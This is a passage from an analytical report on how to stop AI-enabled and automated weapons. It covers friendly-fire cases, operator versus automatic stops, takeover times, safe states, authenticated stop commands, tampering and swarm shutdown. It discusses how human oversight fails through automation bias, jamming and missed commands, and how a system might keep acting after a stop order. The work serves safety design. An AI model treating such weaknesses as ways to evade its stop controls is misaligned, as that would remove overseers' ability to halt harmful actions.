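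A dedicated cease-fire signal that any pilot or officer in the group could send might have shortened the delay. False alarms would be a risk, though, because a ship that held its fire at every signal would be exposed if the next object really were a missile. After hours of attacks, that was a real possibility for Gettysburg.

### The cases compared by step

The table sets the six main cases against the five steps. For Lohatlha, it follows the official account.

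| Case | Time available | Detecting | Deciding | Sending the command | Obeying | Safe state | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Paso, 1989 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Probably failed: the gun fired at a falling target | One killed, one injured |
| Tornado, 2003 | About a minute | Failed | Failed | Not tried | Not tried | Not reached | Two killed |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Unclear | Failed | Failed | Not tried | Not tried | Failed beforehand: standby left the automatic mode on | One killed |
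| Lohatlha, 2007 | Two seconds at most | No time | No time | No time | No time | Failed: the repaired gun could swing freely | Nine killed, 15 injured |
| Chancellorsville, 2013 | Unclear | Slow ashore; the ship's weapons system gave a warning | Failed on the ship | Sent; arrival unclear | Failed, or the command never arrived | Not reached | Two minor injuries, $30 million in damage |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | About a minute for both shots | Failed on the ship, worked elsewhere | Failed for the first two jets | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | One jet lost, crew ejected |

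Chancellorsville is the only case with good evidence that people sent a command the machine did not carry out. In both Patriot cases, the crews could have stopped the attack but did not know they needed to. They needed better information, more time or narrower criteria for firing, and a more reliable off switch would not have helped. The Patriot cases are a reason to doubt any programme's claim that its shutdown button proves it meets the governable principle.

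The table can't show how often attempts to stop a weapon fail, because successes are largely missing from it. An operator who breaks off a bad attack in time leaves no wreckage, and there is usually no public inquiry. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of near misses with Patriot's automatic mode in the 1991 Gulf War, which suggests that some errors ended harmlessly and nobody counted them. Six failures could have come from 60 attempts, a failure rate of 10 per cent, or from 6,000, a rate of 0.1 per cent.

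The choice of cases also affects which steps appear weakest. Four of the six involve air defence, where decisions are unusually fast and many friendly aircraft may be nearby. A set of long-range drone accidents would probably include more lost links. Investigators looking for someone to hold responsible may also pay less attention to a confusing display or a badly designed standby mode, and both the Army's board and the Navy's report on Chancellorsville recommended action against individuals.

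It is harder to say how far these cases apply to weapons that use modern AI. Short warning times, poor communications and misplaced trust don't depend on the kind of software, but how easily investigators can find the cause of a failure might. The British board could identify the criteria that had caused a descending Tornado to be misclassified as an anti-radiation missile, and recommend tighter ones. A classifier that has learned from examples may contain no written criteria, so its developers might have to retrain it and then test whether it still makes the same mistake.

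## Choosing between a human stop and an automatic stop

To prevent accidents like those with Patriot and at Lohatlha, a designer has to decide whether a person or an automatic mechanism will stop the system. The Pentagon's governable principle leaves this choice open.

### Four ways to trigger a stop

A system that relies on an operator's command continues until a person tells it to stop. An automatic cut-off stops the system at a set limit without human input. An automatic pause suspends the attack and prompts an operator to decide whether to continue. Under continuing consent, the system runs only while an operator keeps agreeing, for example by holding down a switch or pressing a button every 30 seconds.

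| Trigger | What speaks for it | How it fails | If the operator does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's command | A person can use information the system lacks, such as news of a ceasefire | The person is late, distracted or convinced the machine is right, or the link is down | The system continues |
| Automatic cut-off | It takes a fraction of a second and needs no attention or radio link | It misses dangers nobody foresaw, and it can stop a sound mission | The system stops if it has reached a limit |
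| Automatic pause | The machine reacts quickly and a person makes the final decision | It never asks about errors it can't detect, and operators may approve out of habit | The system stays paused or resumes, depending on the design |
| Continuing consent | It stops a system whose operator is dead, absent or cut off | An enemy can stop the system by jamming the link, and operators may consent out of habit | The system stops |

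The last column matters most in an emergency, because an overloaded operator may well do nothing. Continuing consent is then the safest of the four, and the Arms Control Association's proposal for lost links, which Klare reported, comes close to it. But continuing consent protects against an absent operator much better than against a mistaken one. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado believed they were under attack and would have kept consenting.

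*Algorithmic Targeting in the Iranian–Israeli Confrontation* finds that people may have little or no means of intervening after launch in some configurations of loitering munitions, swarms and cruise missiles. Unless someone has demonstrated that an abort works, the study treats human oversight of these weapons as limited to the launch decision, when a person chooses the class of target, the area and the time window. Any stop after launch would then have to be automatic.

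### A time budget for a gun and a drone

How far a system gets before it stops depends on its speed and on the delay:

further rounds fired = rate of fire × (time to notice + time to decide + time to act + time the gun takes to respond)

Suppose a gun fires 75 rounds a second at the wrong aircraft, and its operator needs three seconds to notice, decide and act. Even if the gun responds instantly, it fires another 225 rounds. The table compares it with an unarmed surveillance drone that flies at 30 metres a second. (The delays are illustrative.)

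| Delay | Gun | Surveillance drone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds, for an automatic cut-off | 7 or 8 rounds | 3 metres |
| 3 seconds, for an alert operator | 225 rounds | 90 metres |
| 20 seconds, for a slow operator | 1,500 rounds | 600 metres |

If the drone is heading for a border three kilometres away, it will take 100 seconds to get there. Even the slow operator can turn it round with 2.4 kilometres to spare. A human stop is adequate here and probably better than an automatic one, because the operator may know that a commander has just ordered the drone to follow someone towards the border.

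That assumes the operator is watching. An operator who monitors 20 such drones, checking each in turn for ten seconds, leaves each one unwatched for 190 seconds at a time. A drone can fly 5.7 kilometres in that time, so it could cross the border between two checks. The operator needs an alarm or an automatic boundary, even though the drone is no faster than before.

For the gun, a person has to intervene before the first shot. If the gun fires in one-second bursts, a stop that takes three seconds can prevent a later burst but cannot stop the one in progress. Designers could make the gun wait for the operator, but this would leave less time to shoot down a target. Suppose an incoming missile flies at 300 metres a second and the gun can hit it only in the last two kilometres. The gun has less than seven seconds to destroy the missile, and a three-second wait takes nearly half of that time.

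The gun could prompt the operator earlier, however. If its radar picks up the missile ten kilometres away, almost 27 seconds pass before the missile comes within range. The operator can use that time to check the flight schedule and veto the target. This works for threats that appear at a distance, but much less well for those that come over a nearby hill.

### Takeover times in automated driving

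Research on self-driving cars gives some idea of whether three seconds is realistic. In the experiments, a car drives itself until an alarm sounds or a hazard appears, and the driver then has to take control. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 such studies, almost all in simulators. It collected 520 average or median times from the alarm or hazard until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button.

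*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, reports that the average time drivers took to take over control ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72. Drivers of real cars were often faster. In 1,143 cases from four manufacturers, the average for each manufacturer was between 0.83 and 3.10 seconds.

Drivers were slow partly because they had time to spare. Zhang and colleagues cite one experiment in which people braked for a red stop sign after 0.87 seconds on average, and another in which they took 19.8 seconds to respond after a 60-second countdown began. Urgency made drivers quicker, as did practice and an alarm they could hear or feel. Handheld devices and visual tasks slowed them down. For a weapon's crew, this suggests a loud alarm, regular drills and no paperwork at the console.

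A designer shouldn't plan around the average, though, because a minority of drivers take much longer, as Liang and colleagues point out. In one experiment they list, young drivers in dense traffic with no other task took 3.52 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.17. If those times followed a log-normal curve, a common shape for data with a long tail of slow responses, about one driver in ten would need more than five seconds. For 99 per cent of drivers to respond in time, a designer would have to allow just over seven seconds, twice the average.

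Distracted people need even longer. According to one earlier review that Zhang and colleagues summarise, anything under seven seconds is too short for a fully distracted driver; according to another, ten seconds is adequate. But drivers may take a very early request for a false alarm, so Liang and colleagues propose that a car should predict how long its driver will need and add a buffer. Operators could likewise come to treat a gun's warnings as false alarms if it announced targets 27 seconds ahead and most of them turned out to be harmless.

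These times probably underestimate how long a weapon operator would need. Martens and Zhang, who worked on the meta-analysis, caution in *Transition from automated to manual driving* (2020) that its participants knew they were in an experiment, and that it measured how fast people took over, not how well. Someone in a simulator expects something to happen, but an operator hours into a quiet watch may not, a problem Hawley stressed with Patriot. A driver can also usually see the obstacle, whereas an operator has to judge whether a mark on a screen is a missile or a friendly aircraft, and may get no alarm at all. Three seconds is a fair assumption for an alert operator who gets a clear warning, but is optimistic otherwise.

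### Operators who trust the machine

An operator with plenty of time may still let a mistaken attack go ahead. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system's output instead of checking for oneself. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, explains that this bias leads to omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the system didn't flag it, and commission errors, in which they follow a wrong instruction or recommendation from the system. The Patriot crew made a commission error when they accepted that the Tornado was a missile.

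Supervisors of uncrewed ships can make both kinds of error, according to *Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, a research review. They become complacent and take in less raw information about the task they have handed over. This makes it harder to intervene late, because they first have to work out what is going on.

Time pressure makes this worse. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* describes a hypothetical fighter pilot who supervises an armed drone while flying a mission. The drone's software quickly produces a list of targets that includes a civilian aircraft wrongly tagged as a threat. A pilot who is rushed, busy and inclined to trust the list might overlook the error.

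The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation goes further in *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), claiming that human supervision of automatic weapons "collapses under realistic operational conditions" and turns into rubber-stamping. This seems too sweeping. The driving experiments show that people usually respond when they have a clear alarm and a few seconds, and many military systems are slow enough to allow that much time. But the group is probably right about a fast gun whose display shows an ordinary engagement.

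An automatic pause reduces omission errors because it draws the operator's attention to a particular target. It does less to reduce commission errors, particularly if the prompt highlights the answer the machine recommends. A designer could instead show the evidence without a recommendation, or require the operator to consult a separate source, such as the flight schedule, before the attack resumes. Both steps take time, so neither would suit a gun that must fire within seven seconds.

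### Why the board allowed an automatic stop

The Defense Innovation Board gave three reasons why people can't supervise every AI system all the time: the scale of the interactions, the time available and the cost. The 20 drones above illustrate the problem of scale, and the gun illustrates the problem of time. Brookings notes that Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, had made a similar point, that "communications and processing speed tilt the equation against human decision making". The Board added that people remain responsible for the systems even when they aren't supervising them.

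The separate supervisor that board member Milo Medin proposed could be fairly simple. According to Breaking Defense's *Ethical AI For War?* (2019), it could be conventional software with fixed if-then rules or, in some cases, a hardware cut-out that makes an action physically impossible. Old fighter planes had such a device, an interrupter gear that kept the machine gun from firing while a propeller blade was in the way.

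Michael McQuade said the wording would also allow an AI to control the off switch. This would be riskier than using simple rules. An AI monitor might recognise dangers that no rule covers, but testers would have two unpredictable systems to examine. Simple rules are easier to test, and a programme can compensate for the dangers they miss by also keeping an operator's stop command.

### Stopping a defence during an attack

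The main objection to an automatic stop is that it can switch off a defence just when people need it, because the attack itself can trigger the stop. A ship under attack by a dozen missiles is likely to fire faster than usual, face jamming and detect objects unlike those in its software's training data. Any of these could trigger a monitor designed to detect faults. If the monitor then shut down the ship's gun, the next missile might hit.

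Whether to stop at an alarm depends on the harm that could follow either way. Let p be the chance that the alarm is real, C the harm from carrying on when it is real, and D the harm from stopping when it is false. Stopping does less harm on average if

p > D / (C + D)

In a peacetime exercise, stopping the gun costs little. If C is 100 and D is 1, the gun should stop when the alarm has more than about a 1 per cent chance of being real. During a missile attack, a false stop could be as bad as a real fault. With C and D both at 100, the threshold rises to 50 per cent. An alarm with a 9 per cent chance of being real, like those of the monitor in the earlier example, should therefore stop the gun in the exercise but not in the attack. (The harm figures are invented.)

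So a programme can use different stop triggers in different situations. The gun could cut off automatically in exercises, pause automatically on ordinary guard duty, and stop on an operator's command when under attack. This fits the 2016 American statement on human judgement. As the Defense Innovation Board quotes it, the relevant factors include the weapon's function, how close civilians are, the kind of risk and the aim of the mission. The board also suggested layered authorisations, so that a more dangerous mode might need a higher officer's approval.

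Modes also create risks. Someone has to select the right mode and remember which one is active. A Patriot battery shot down the F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the launchers came off standby in automatic mode. Relaxing the stop in combat also removes protection when friendly aircraft are most exposed, as they were over Kuwait and the Red Sea.

A narrower automatic stop avoids much of this trouble. Like the interrupter gear, a cut-off that only keeps a ship's gun from firing towards a friendly ship could stay on in every mode, because the gun can still defend against threats from every other direction. It wouldn't prevent the gun from firing at a misidentified aircraft in an open part of the sky, so the choice of mode still matters there.

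### AI that acts under human monitoring

In its April 2026 targeting doctrine, the Pentagon foresees AI that initiates actions while people monitor it. According to NDTV, a new chapter on the future of targeting calls current practice "human in the loop" because a person initiates actions. The chapter also says that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress may require "completely autonomous systems".

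President Trump told Time magazine in early April that a human would always make lethal decisions, according to Good Morning America. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the Department's AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously. These statements don't strictly contradict the doctrine, which is about the future, and "actions" could include steps short of an attack, such as sending a drone to take a second look. But if the chapter does describe future attacks, the promise that a human will always decide would be hard to keep.

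If AI initiated attacks and only an operator's command could stop them, every attack would go ahead while the operator was busy. When a person has to initiate attacks, no attacks start during that time.

Suppose, using invented figures, that an AI proposes 1,000 attacks, of which ten are wrong. The operator has time to examine 60 per cent of them, never rejects a sound one, and catches 80 per cent of the wrong ones examined. If the operator has to approve each attack, about 595 go ahead, including on average 1.2 wrong ones. If the AI attacks unless the operator objects, about 995 go ahead, including on average 5.2 wrong ones. The second arrangement allows two-thirds more attacks, but more than four times as many wrong ones. A commander who badly needs the extra 400 attacks might accept that, but should know that the operator's ability to stop an attack has become the main protection against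 mistakes.

The doctrine also predicts that AI will shorten the time between detecting a target and firing at it, which leaves less time for a person to stop the attack. It warns against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but doesn't supply them. An automatic pause for doubtful targets would restore some of the lost protection. So would requiring the operator's continuing consent to the mission as a whole, since the attacks would at least stop if the operator left the console.

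A human stop also depends on someone monitoring the system. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, published a survey of officials on ten Pentagon AI projects, including some that identify targets. Three of the ten officials didn't know whether anyone would monitor their system continuously after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The ten projects are a small sample of more than 300, and some were at an early stage. But a programme that plans to rely on an operator's command has to decide early who will monitor the system, because that decision determines how many consoles, crews and alarms it needs.

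## Designing the stop and the state that follows it

After a person or a monitor triggers a stop, the system must carry it out and reach a safe state, the condition that does the least harm. The Pentagon's governable principle does not specify that condition. Civilian engineers have written detailed rules about it, first for factory machines and more recently for driverless cars, and many of those rules also suit weapons.

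### Emergency stops on factory machines

On a factory machine, the emergency stop is usually a red button. iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery* summarises the rules in ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops. A single human action must start the stop, and the function must always be available and override the machine's other functions. The stop must stay in force until a person deliberately resets it by hand, and the reset must not set the machine moving again. Each button has a span of control, which can be a section of a machine, the whole machine or a group of machines.

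An emergency stop doesn't replace guards and other protection. According to iTeh Standards' *EN ISO 13850:2015* (2015), the stop must not interfere with functions such as releasing trapped people. For example, a press that has closed on a worker's hand may need power to open again. The standard excludes machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. Some weapons would fit that exception at certain moments, as a missile would half a second before impact.

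Another standard, IEC 60204-1, sorts stops into three categories by what happens to the power for the actuators (the motors and other parts that make a machine move).

| Category | Power to the actuators | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cut at once | A fire, when people have to get out |
| 1 | Kept on while the machine stops under control, then cut | A cold mill, which holds sheet metal under high tension |
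| 2 | Kept on during the stop and afterwards | A pause before an operator moves the machine in small steps |

These examples come from the trade magazine Control Design, which explains that cutting the mill's power at once would leave tension on the sheet and might break it. A category 1 stop reduces the tension before cutting the power.

When a Category 0 stop cuts the power, a heavy machine coasts until friction stops it, and Schneider Electric's *Definitions* warns people to stay out of the area in the meantime. Braking with the motor may stop the machine sooner, but only if the motor's controls still work, so Category 1 also cuts the power at the end.

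A category 2 stop leaves the machine able to move again. According to *Stop Category*, by the sensor maker wenglor, engineers may use categories 0 and 1 to shut down a machine when there is danger, but not category 2. This rule makes sense for a lathe, which is harmless without power, but not for an aircraft.

### The minimal risk condition of automated cars

A driverless car can't safely switch off in the middle of motorway traffic. SAE J3016, the standard vocabulary for driving automation, uses the term "minimal risk condition" for a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines the condition similarly and uses a separate term, "minimal risk manoeuvre", for how the car reaches it.

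UN Regulation 157 covers cars that keep their lane automatically while a driver stands ready to take over. If the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over, the car starts a manoeuvre to bring itself to a stop. It normally waits at least ten seconds after the request and aims to brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared. At 60 kilometres an hour, a car that waited ten seconds and then braked at that rate would travel about 200 metres between the request and standstill, most of it before braking began.

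The newest UN rules also cover cars with no driver on standby. A UN forum on vehicle regulations adopted them on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Under a United Nations notice (2026), governments have six months from 30 July to object to one of the two texts, draft Regulation 185. It will count as adopted at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the parties object.

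The new rules use the term "mitigated risk condition", which is more accurate, since a car stopped in a motorway lane at night is not at minimal risk. They specify when a car must reach this condition, but not how it should do so or where it should stop. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes proposed guidance that would fill part of this gap. Under the proposal, the car should be fully stopped with its parking brake on, and it could stop in the lane, on the hard shoulder or in the nearest parking space.

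In April 2026 the engineering society SAE pointed out another gap, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Manufacturers would have to report a car's failure to reach the condition, but not a stop in an unsafe place or a conflict with other traffic on the way there. A weapons programme that logged only whether its drones had stopped would likewise record a drone that came down on a road as a success.

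### How a robotaxi dragged a pedestrian

On 2 October 2023, a car hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her in front of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi ran over her and stopped. Fortune (2024) reports that the taxi's software then misclassified the accident as a side-impact collision and began to pull over, with the woman trapped underneath. The taxi dragged her 20 feet (about six metres), and she survived with severe injuries.

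According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, the engineering consultancy Exponent found that the car's software failed to detect where the pedestrian was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about the car's own position. As a result, the car kept going instead of making an emergency stop.

Smith (2024) points out that Exponent's analysis was part of a report by a law firm that had both Cruise and General Motors as clients. That is a good reason to be cautious about the report's findings on how Cruise dealt with regulators, but the basic sequence of events isn't in dispute. Cruise itself has described the pullover and the dragging.

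The taxi had already stopped, and moving again was safe only if its software was right about what it had hit. Pulling over is sensible after a minor collision because it clears the lane. But if dragging someone does 1,000 times as much harm as blocking a lane, pulling over makes sense only when the chance that someone is under the car is below one in 1,000. Software can rarely be that sure just after a collision, when its sensors may be damaged or blocked. The definition of the minimal risk condition doesn't help, because it is about reducing the risk of a crash, and this crash had already happened.

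Regulators have since considered stricter rules. A draft of the global UN rules would have required a car to remain stationary after a collision unless a road safety agent directed it to move. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers, objected that such help may not arrive quickly in many parts of the United States. The objection has some force, since a car waiting on a railway crossing for the police isn't safe. But it supports having someone look under the car before it moves, rather than letting the car decide by itself.

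In some cases, European law allows an operator on board or at a remote console to ask a vehicle that has stopped after a minimal risk manoeuvre to move to a better place nearby, at no more than 6 kilometres an hour. At that speed, the vehicle would cover six metres in under four seconds, so the operator needs a camera that shows what is underneath. For automated valet parking, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) requires a vehicle that detects damage or misuse to go directly to the minimal risk condition. The vehicle may leave that condition if a driver takes over and drives it manually.

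### Choosing a safe state for four weapons

A designer can apply the same method to a weapon by listing the states a stop might leave it in, who would be in danger in each state, and which parts must keep working for the weapon to reach it. The answers change during a mission, as the table shows for four cases.

| Weapon | If all power goes | Usually a better safe state | What has to keep working |
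|---|---|---|---|
| Ground gun | It can't fire electrically, but may coast round or keep a round in a hot barrel | Firing circuit open, barrel locked in a safe direction, chamber empty | Brakes and the turning motor, for a few seconds |
| Armed drone in flight | It falls somewhere ahead | Weapons safe, then circling, returning or landing in an empty area | Engine, controls and navigation |
| Missile near impact | It probably still hits the target or something close by | A turn towards empty ground or sea if there is time; otherwise a disarmed warhead | Steering, or at least the fuze |
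| Uncrewed boat | It drifts | Warhead safe, holding position away from traffic | Engine, steering and navigation |

Cutting the gun's firing power at once is nearly always right, but cutting the power that turns it may not be. If the gun is swinging at 60 degrees a second when someone stops it, and only friction slows it, by 20 degrees a second every second, it coasts for three seconds and turns another 90 degrees. A brake 12 times as strong stops it in a quarter of a second, after 7.5 degrees. The difference matters if a round in the hot barrel goes off by itself. A brake that grips when the power fails would stop the gun quickly even with the turning power cut. The gun at Lohatlha, which had a mechanical fault, needed this kind of protection.

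A power cut is much more dangerous for an armed drone at 3,000 metres. If it is flying at 50 metres a second and everything switches off, it falls for about 25 seconds and lands more than a kilometre ahead, ignoring air resistance. If only the engine stops and a battery keeps the controls working, a drone that glides 15 metres for every metre it descends can travel 45 kilometres, far enough to avoid most towns. Circling with the engine on is better still, but only until the fuel runs low. A programme therefore needs a second safe state for when the first can no longer be maintained, with landing places the commander has chosen before take-off.

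For a missile, the safe state depends on the seconds remaining. If a missile can accelerate sideways at a metres per second squared for t seconds, it moves off its path by about

d = ½ × a × t²

A weapon flying at 250 metres a second and turning at five times the acceleration of gravity needs about 3.5 seconds to miss a building by 300 metres, so an abort command has to take effect about 900 metres before impact. In a city, missing by 300 metres may mean hitting another building, so the weapon has to turn towards a place somebody has picked beforehand.

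After that point, disarming the warhead may be the only way left to reduce the harm. A disarmed 500-kilogram missile travelling at 250 metres a second still has kinetic energy equivalent to about four kilograms of TNT, and any remaining fuel adds to that. But a 200-kilogram warhead would release roughly 50 times as much energy as the impact alone. Disarming may also become impossible in the last fraction of a second, and the designers should tell commanders exactly when.

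Without power, the boat stays afloat but drifts. In a current of one metre a second, it would travel 3.6 kilometres in an hour and nearly 30 in an eight-hour night. It could enter a shipping lane, and it may have explosives on board. It could anchor in shallow water, but in deep water it needs its engine to stay in place. Lights and a radio beacon would warn other ships, but would also reveal its position to an enemy.

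Holding position and circling both resemble a category 2 stop, which engineers are not allowed to use as an emergency stop on factory machines. A weapons designer can resolve this by specifying a separate stop for each function. The drone's engine and controls stay on, while the circuit that releases its missiles loses power immediately, as in a category 0 stop. The deactivation rule in DoD Directive 3000.09 allows this approach.

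### Keeping the stop independent of the software

A stop shouldn't depend on the software it is supposed to stop. Cruise's taxi relied on its own faulty assessment of the accident to select a way to reach safety. On a gun, an independent stop could be a separate cable from the console to a relay in the firing circuit, with its own power supply and no software in between. Test ranges similarly fit missiles with a separate receiver and battery for ending a flight, and require that equipment to meet a strict reliability figure.

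Even a small shared weakness undoes much of the benefit. Suppose that a gun's software goes wrong on one mission in 1,000 and the stop fails once in 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, both occur on one mission in 100,000. If one in ten of the software faults also disables the stop, perhaps because both use the same processor, the figure rises to about 11 in 100,000. (These rates are invented.)

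A fully independent stop is harder to build when the safe state requires more than switching something off. One relay can open a firing circuit, but a drone that has to fly home needs navigation, an engine and working controls, any of which may have failed. It would make sense to build the stop in layers, with a simple independent device that makes the weapons safe at once and ordinary flight software that then tries to bring the drone home. If the drone strays on the way, the independent device would end the flight over the emptiest ground available.

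The stop also has to work in every mode. The withdrawn 1996 edition of the machinery standard, ISO (1996), stated this explicitly. The rule suits weapons because crews use them in training, maintenance and manual modes as well as in combat. The crew at Lohatlha, for example, had set the gun to manual.

### No automatic restart

In the second Patriot shootdown, a launcher fired as soon as it came off standby. The factory rule that resetting a stop must not restart the machine could have prevented this. Ending standby would only have made the launcher available again, and the crew would have had to take a separate action to fire it.

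A weapon needs a slightly broader version of the rule. After a reset, the weapon should start with an empty target list so that it doesn't resume attacking the aircraft that caused the stop. It should also stay stopped if its computer reboots, because otherwise a brief power cut could put it back in automatic mode without anyone choosing that.

Requiring the crew to rearm the gun separately after a reset takes a few seconds, which may matter under attack. A well-designed console could let them do both with two quick switches in about two seconds. That short delay is worth accepting to ensure that the gun won't fire merely because someone has reset it.

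### False stop commands and tampering

A weapon has to authenticate a stop command, that is, check that it comes from someone entitled to send it. If any radio could stop a drone, an enemy would send the command as soon as the drone appeared. An emergency stop button on a factory floor needs no such check, because the worst result of a prank is usually lost production.

In one common method, the console and the drone share a secret key. The console numbers each command and uses the key to calculate a short code from the command and its number. The drone makes the same calculation and obeys only if the codes match and the number is higher than the last one it accepted. The drone therefore rejects a real stop command that an enemy has recorded and played back later. With a 64-bit code, a random guess succeeds about once in 18 billion billion attempts. An enemy who made 1,000 guesses a second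 for ten hours would have about two chances in a trillion of guessing a valid code.

The more likely danger is that the authentication check will reject a genuine stop command. If someone has loaded the wrong key, the check can't distinguish the operator's command from an enemy's. The crew should therefore send a test command before every launch, with the key and radio they would use for a real stop. The console can add the authentication code automatically, so the operator doesn't have to enter a password and the stop still takes only one press, as the machinery standard requires.

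An enemy who recovers a crashed drone can also recover its key. If every drone shares that key, the enemy could use it to shut down the rest, so each drone should have its own. Stopping many drones at once is a problem for swarm design.

Designers also have to consider tampering by their own side. A crew whose gun keeps stopping needlessly may be tempted to bypass the cut-off. A seal and an automatic record would reveal the bypass, but reducing the needless stops would probably do more good. In its 2022 regulation, the European Commission asks carmakers to describe their protection against "simple unauthorised activation/operation" and interventions. This is a useful minimum for weapons too, although a hostile army will try more than simple methods.

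### Where the factory analogy breaks down

Factory engineers often wire a stop circuit so that a broken wire stops the machine. This is sensible where wires seldom break and stopping does little harm. A drone's equivalent of a broken wire is a lost radio link, which an enemy can cause deliberately. If every drone turned back on losing its link, a jammer would be a cheap and complete defence against them. Authentication doesn't help, because a jammer can block genuine commands without sending false ones.

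One compromise is to respond in stages. When the link drops, the drone could immediately lose permission to begin new attacks, keep patrolling for five minutes in case the link returns, and then fly home. This gives up some missions but leaves the enemy less control over the drone. It doesn't settle what a drone should do if it is already attacking a target that its operator selected. If the drone broke off, the enemy could protect every target by jamming the link.

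Civilian rules also rest on the assumption that stopping a machine removes a danger without creating a much larger one. A stopped robotaxi may block an ambulance, but fully shutting down the gun that protects an airfield from missiles may leave the airfield exposed for too long. If the gun takes ten minutes to restart, a missile flying at 300 metres a second can cover 180 kilometres in that time.

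This is a reason to keep the radar and computers running during a stop, so that the crew can still see threats and return the gun to action in seconds. The risk, as with Patriot's standby mode, is that the software stays ready to fire. A relay in the firing circuit that only the crew can close would avoid most of that risk while keeping the restart quick. The console should also warn the airfield that the gun is out of action, so that people can take shelter and another weapon can take over.

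It may be unclear whom the safe state should protect. A drone that lands in an enemy's field hurts nobody, but the enemy can take its software and keys. Self-destruction protects those secrets but endangers anyone underneath, yet the Geneva draft of December 2025 accepts it as an alternative to deactivation. Self-destruction is an easy choice over open sea, but over a town the drone should erase its keys and land in the emptiest place it can reach, even if the enemy then recovers the wreck.

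## Stopping drone swarms and networked systems

A drone swarm is a group of drones that coordinate over a shared network to carry out a task. To stop a swarm, an operator has to get every drone into a safe state, including any that are out of radio contact, without causing collisions. One of the best public records of an attempt to do this comes from a light show. Show drones are simpler than a military swarm because each flies its own programmed path, but their pilots also have to stop hundreds of aircraft at once.

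On 14 July 2023, a crew launched 500 show drones at Victoria Harbour in Melbourne, in wind that exceeded the drones' limit. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's investigation report, *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2*, describes what happened. Within 30 seconds of the swarm moving towards the water, more than half the drones were reporting errors. The pilot in command ordered them to hold position but had not selected any drones, so the command reached none of them. Five seconds later, a second attempt reached every drone still connected to the control computer. About a minute after that, the computer had lost contact with almost 400 drones. Many were holding position, some were flying back and others were landing on the spot. Seven drones that were still connected were continuing the show. In all, 427 ended up in the harbour.

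Holding position was also a poor safe state in that wind, because the drones couldn't keep their places and had no sensors for avoiding each other.

### Why a group is harder to stop than one machine

An operator can stop a single drone by commanding or disabling its controller. Swarm designers often avoid relying on one controller because an enemy could disable it. *Swarm Relays* (2019), a paper on robots that form communication chains, says that ideally the failure of one robot shouldn't compromise the mission. That redundancy also makes it harder for an operator to end the mission.

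In *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*, Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues (2023) describe the trade-offs between central and decentralised control of a swarm they built for OFFSET, a programme of the US military research agency DARPA. They assigned tasks centrally, partly because it gave them much more control over which vehicle did what. But if the central software failed or couldn't reach a vehicle, nobody could command that vehicle, so they planned to spread the software across the swarm. A partner company had already tested a decentralised version, in which vehicles could take on tasks through their neighbours without direct contact with the operator's system. Such vehicles can keep working even when the operator wants to stop them but can't reach them.

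Radio contact with a swarm is usually partial. *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (Brown and Adams, 2023) describes a fleet of 183 vehicles whose messages all went through one base station. In a mock town, a building or a tree could cut a vehicle off from the base station and so from the rest of the swarm. *Adaptive Application Behaviour for Robot Swarms using Mixed-Criticality* (2023) warns that researchers often assume perfect transmission within a given radius, although swarm behaviours break down when communication is imperfect.

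A machine that misses a stop command may also keep following its last order. *Field Notes on Deploying Research Robots in Public Spaces* (2024) reports that, in early tests, a robot went out of range just before the stop command arrived, and its motor controller kept executing the previous message. In a swarm, a drone could also pass the old order on. For example, it might receive order 41, "attack", fly behind a hill and miss order 42, "stop", then relay order 41 to its neighbours when it comes back into range. The numbering check used in authentication prevents this if drones also apply it to orders from their neighbours.

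A swarm can also do things that none of its members does. Suppose each of 200 drones may attack at most once every ten minutes. Every drone can obey that limit while the swarm makes 20 attacks a minute, and a monitor aboard any one drone would detect no violation. The swarm as a whole also needs a limit, preferably one that works when the drones can't track each other's attacks. A commander could assign each drone its own time slots before launch, so that no more than two may attack in any minute. But a drone may then find a target when its next slot is an hour away.

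### Four ways to stop a swarm

**Broadcast stop.** The operator sends one message to every drone, usually several times, and each drone that receives it stops. The Melbourne pilot's mistake is a good reason for an emergency stop to apply to every drone unless the operator chooses otherwise. The network also needs spare capacity for the message. Taranta and colleagues found that when large numbers of radios transmitted at once, their early network lost so much data that it was practically unusable. If 200 drones all confirmed a stop at once, they could cause the same problem, so it would be better to stagger their replies. Some networks drop less important traffic when the connection deteriorates, and stop commands should be the last thing they drop.

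In member-to-member relay, each drone that receives the stop command repeats it once to its neighbours, so the command can travel around a building or beyond the range of the operator's radio. Drones have to keep relaying after they stop, because one that lands and switches off its radio may cut off the drones behind it. In Taranta and colleagues' network, a receiver could detect a gap in the numbering of important messages and request the missing one. This recovers scattered losses but does not help a drone that receives no messages.

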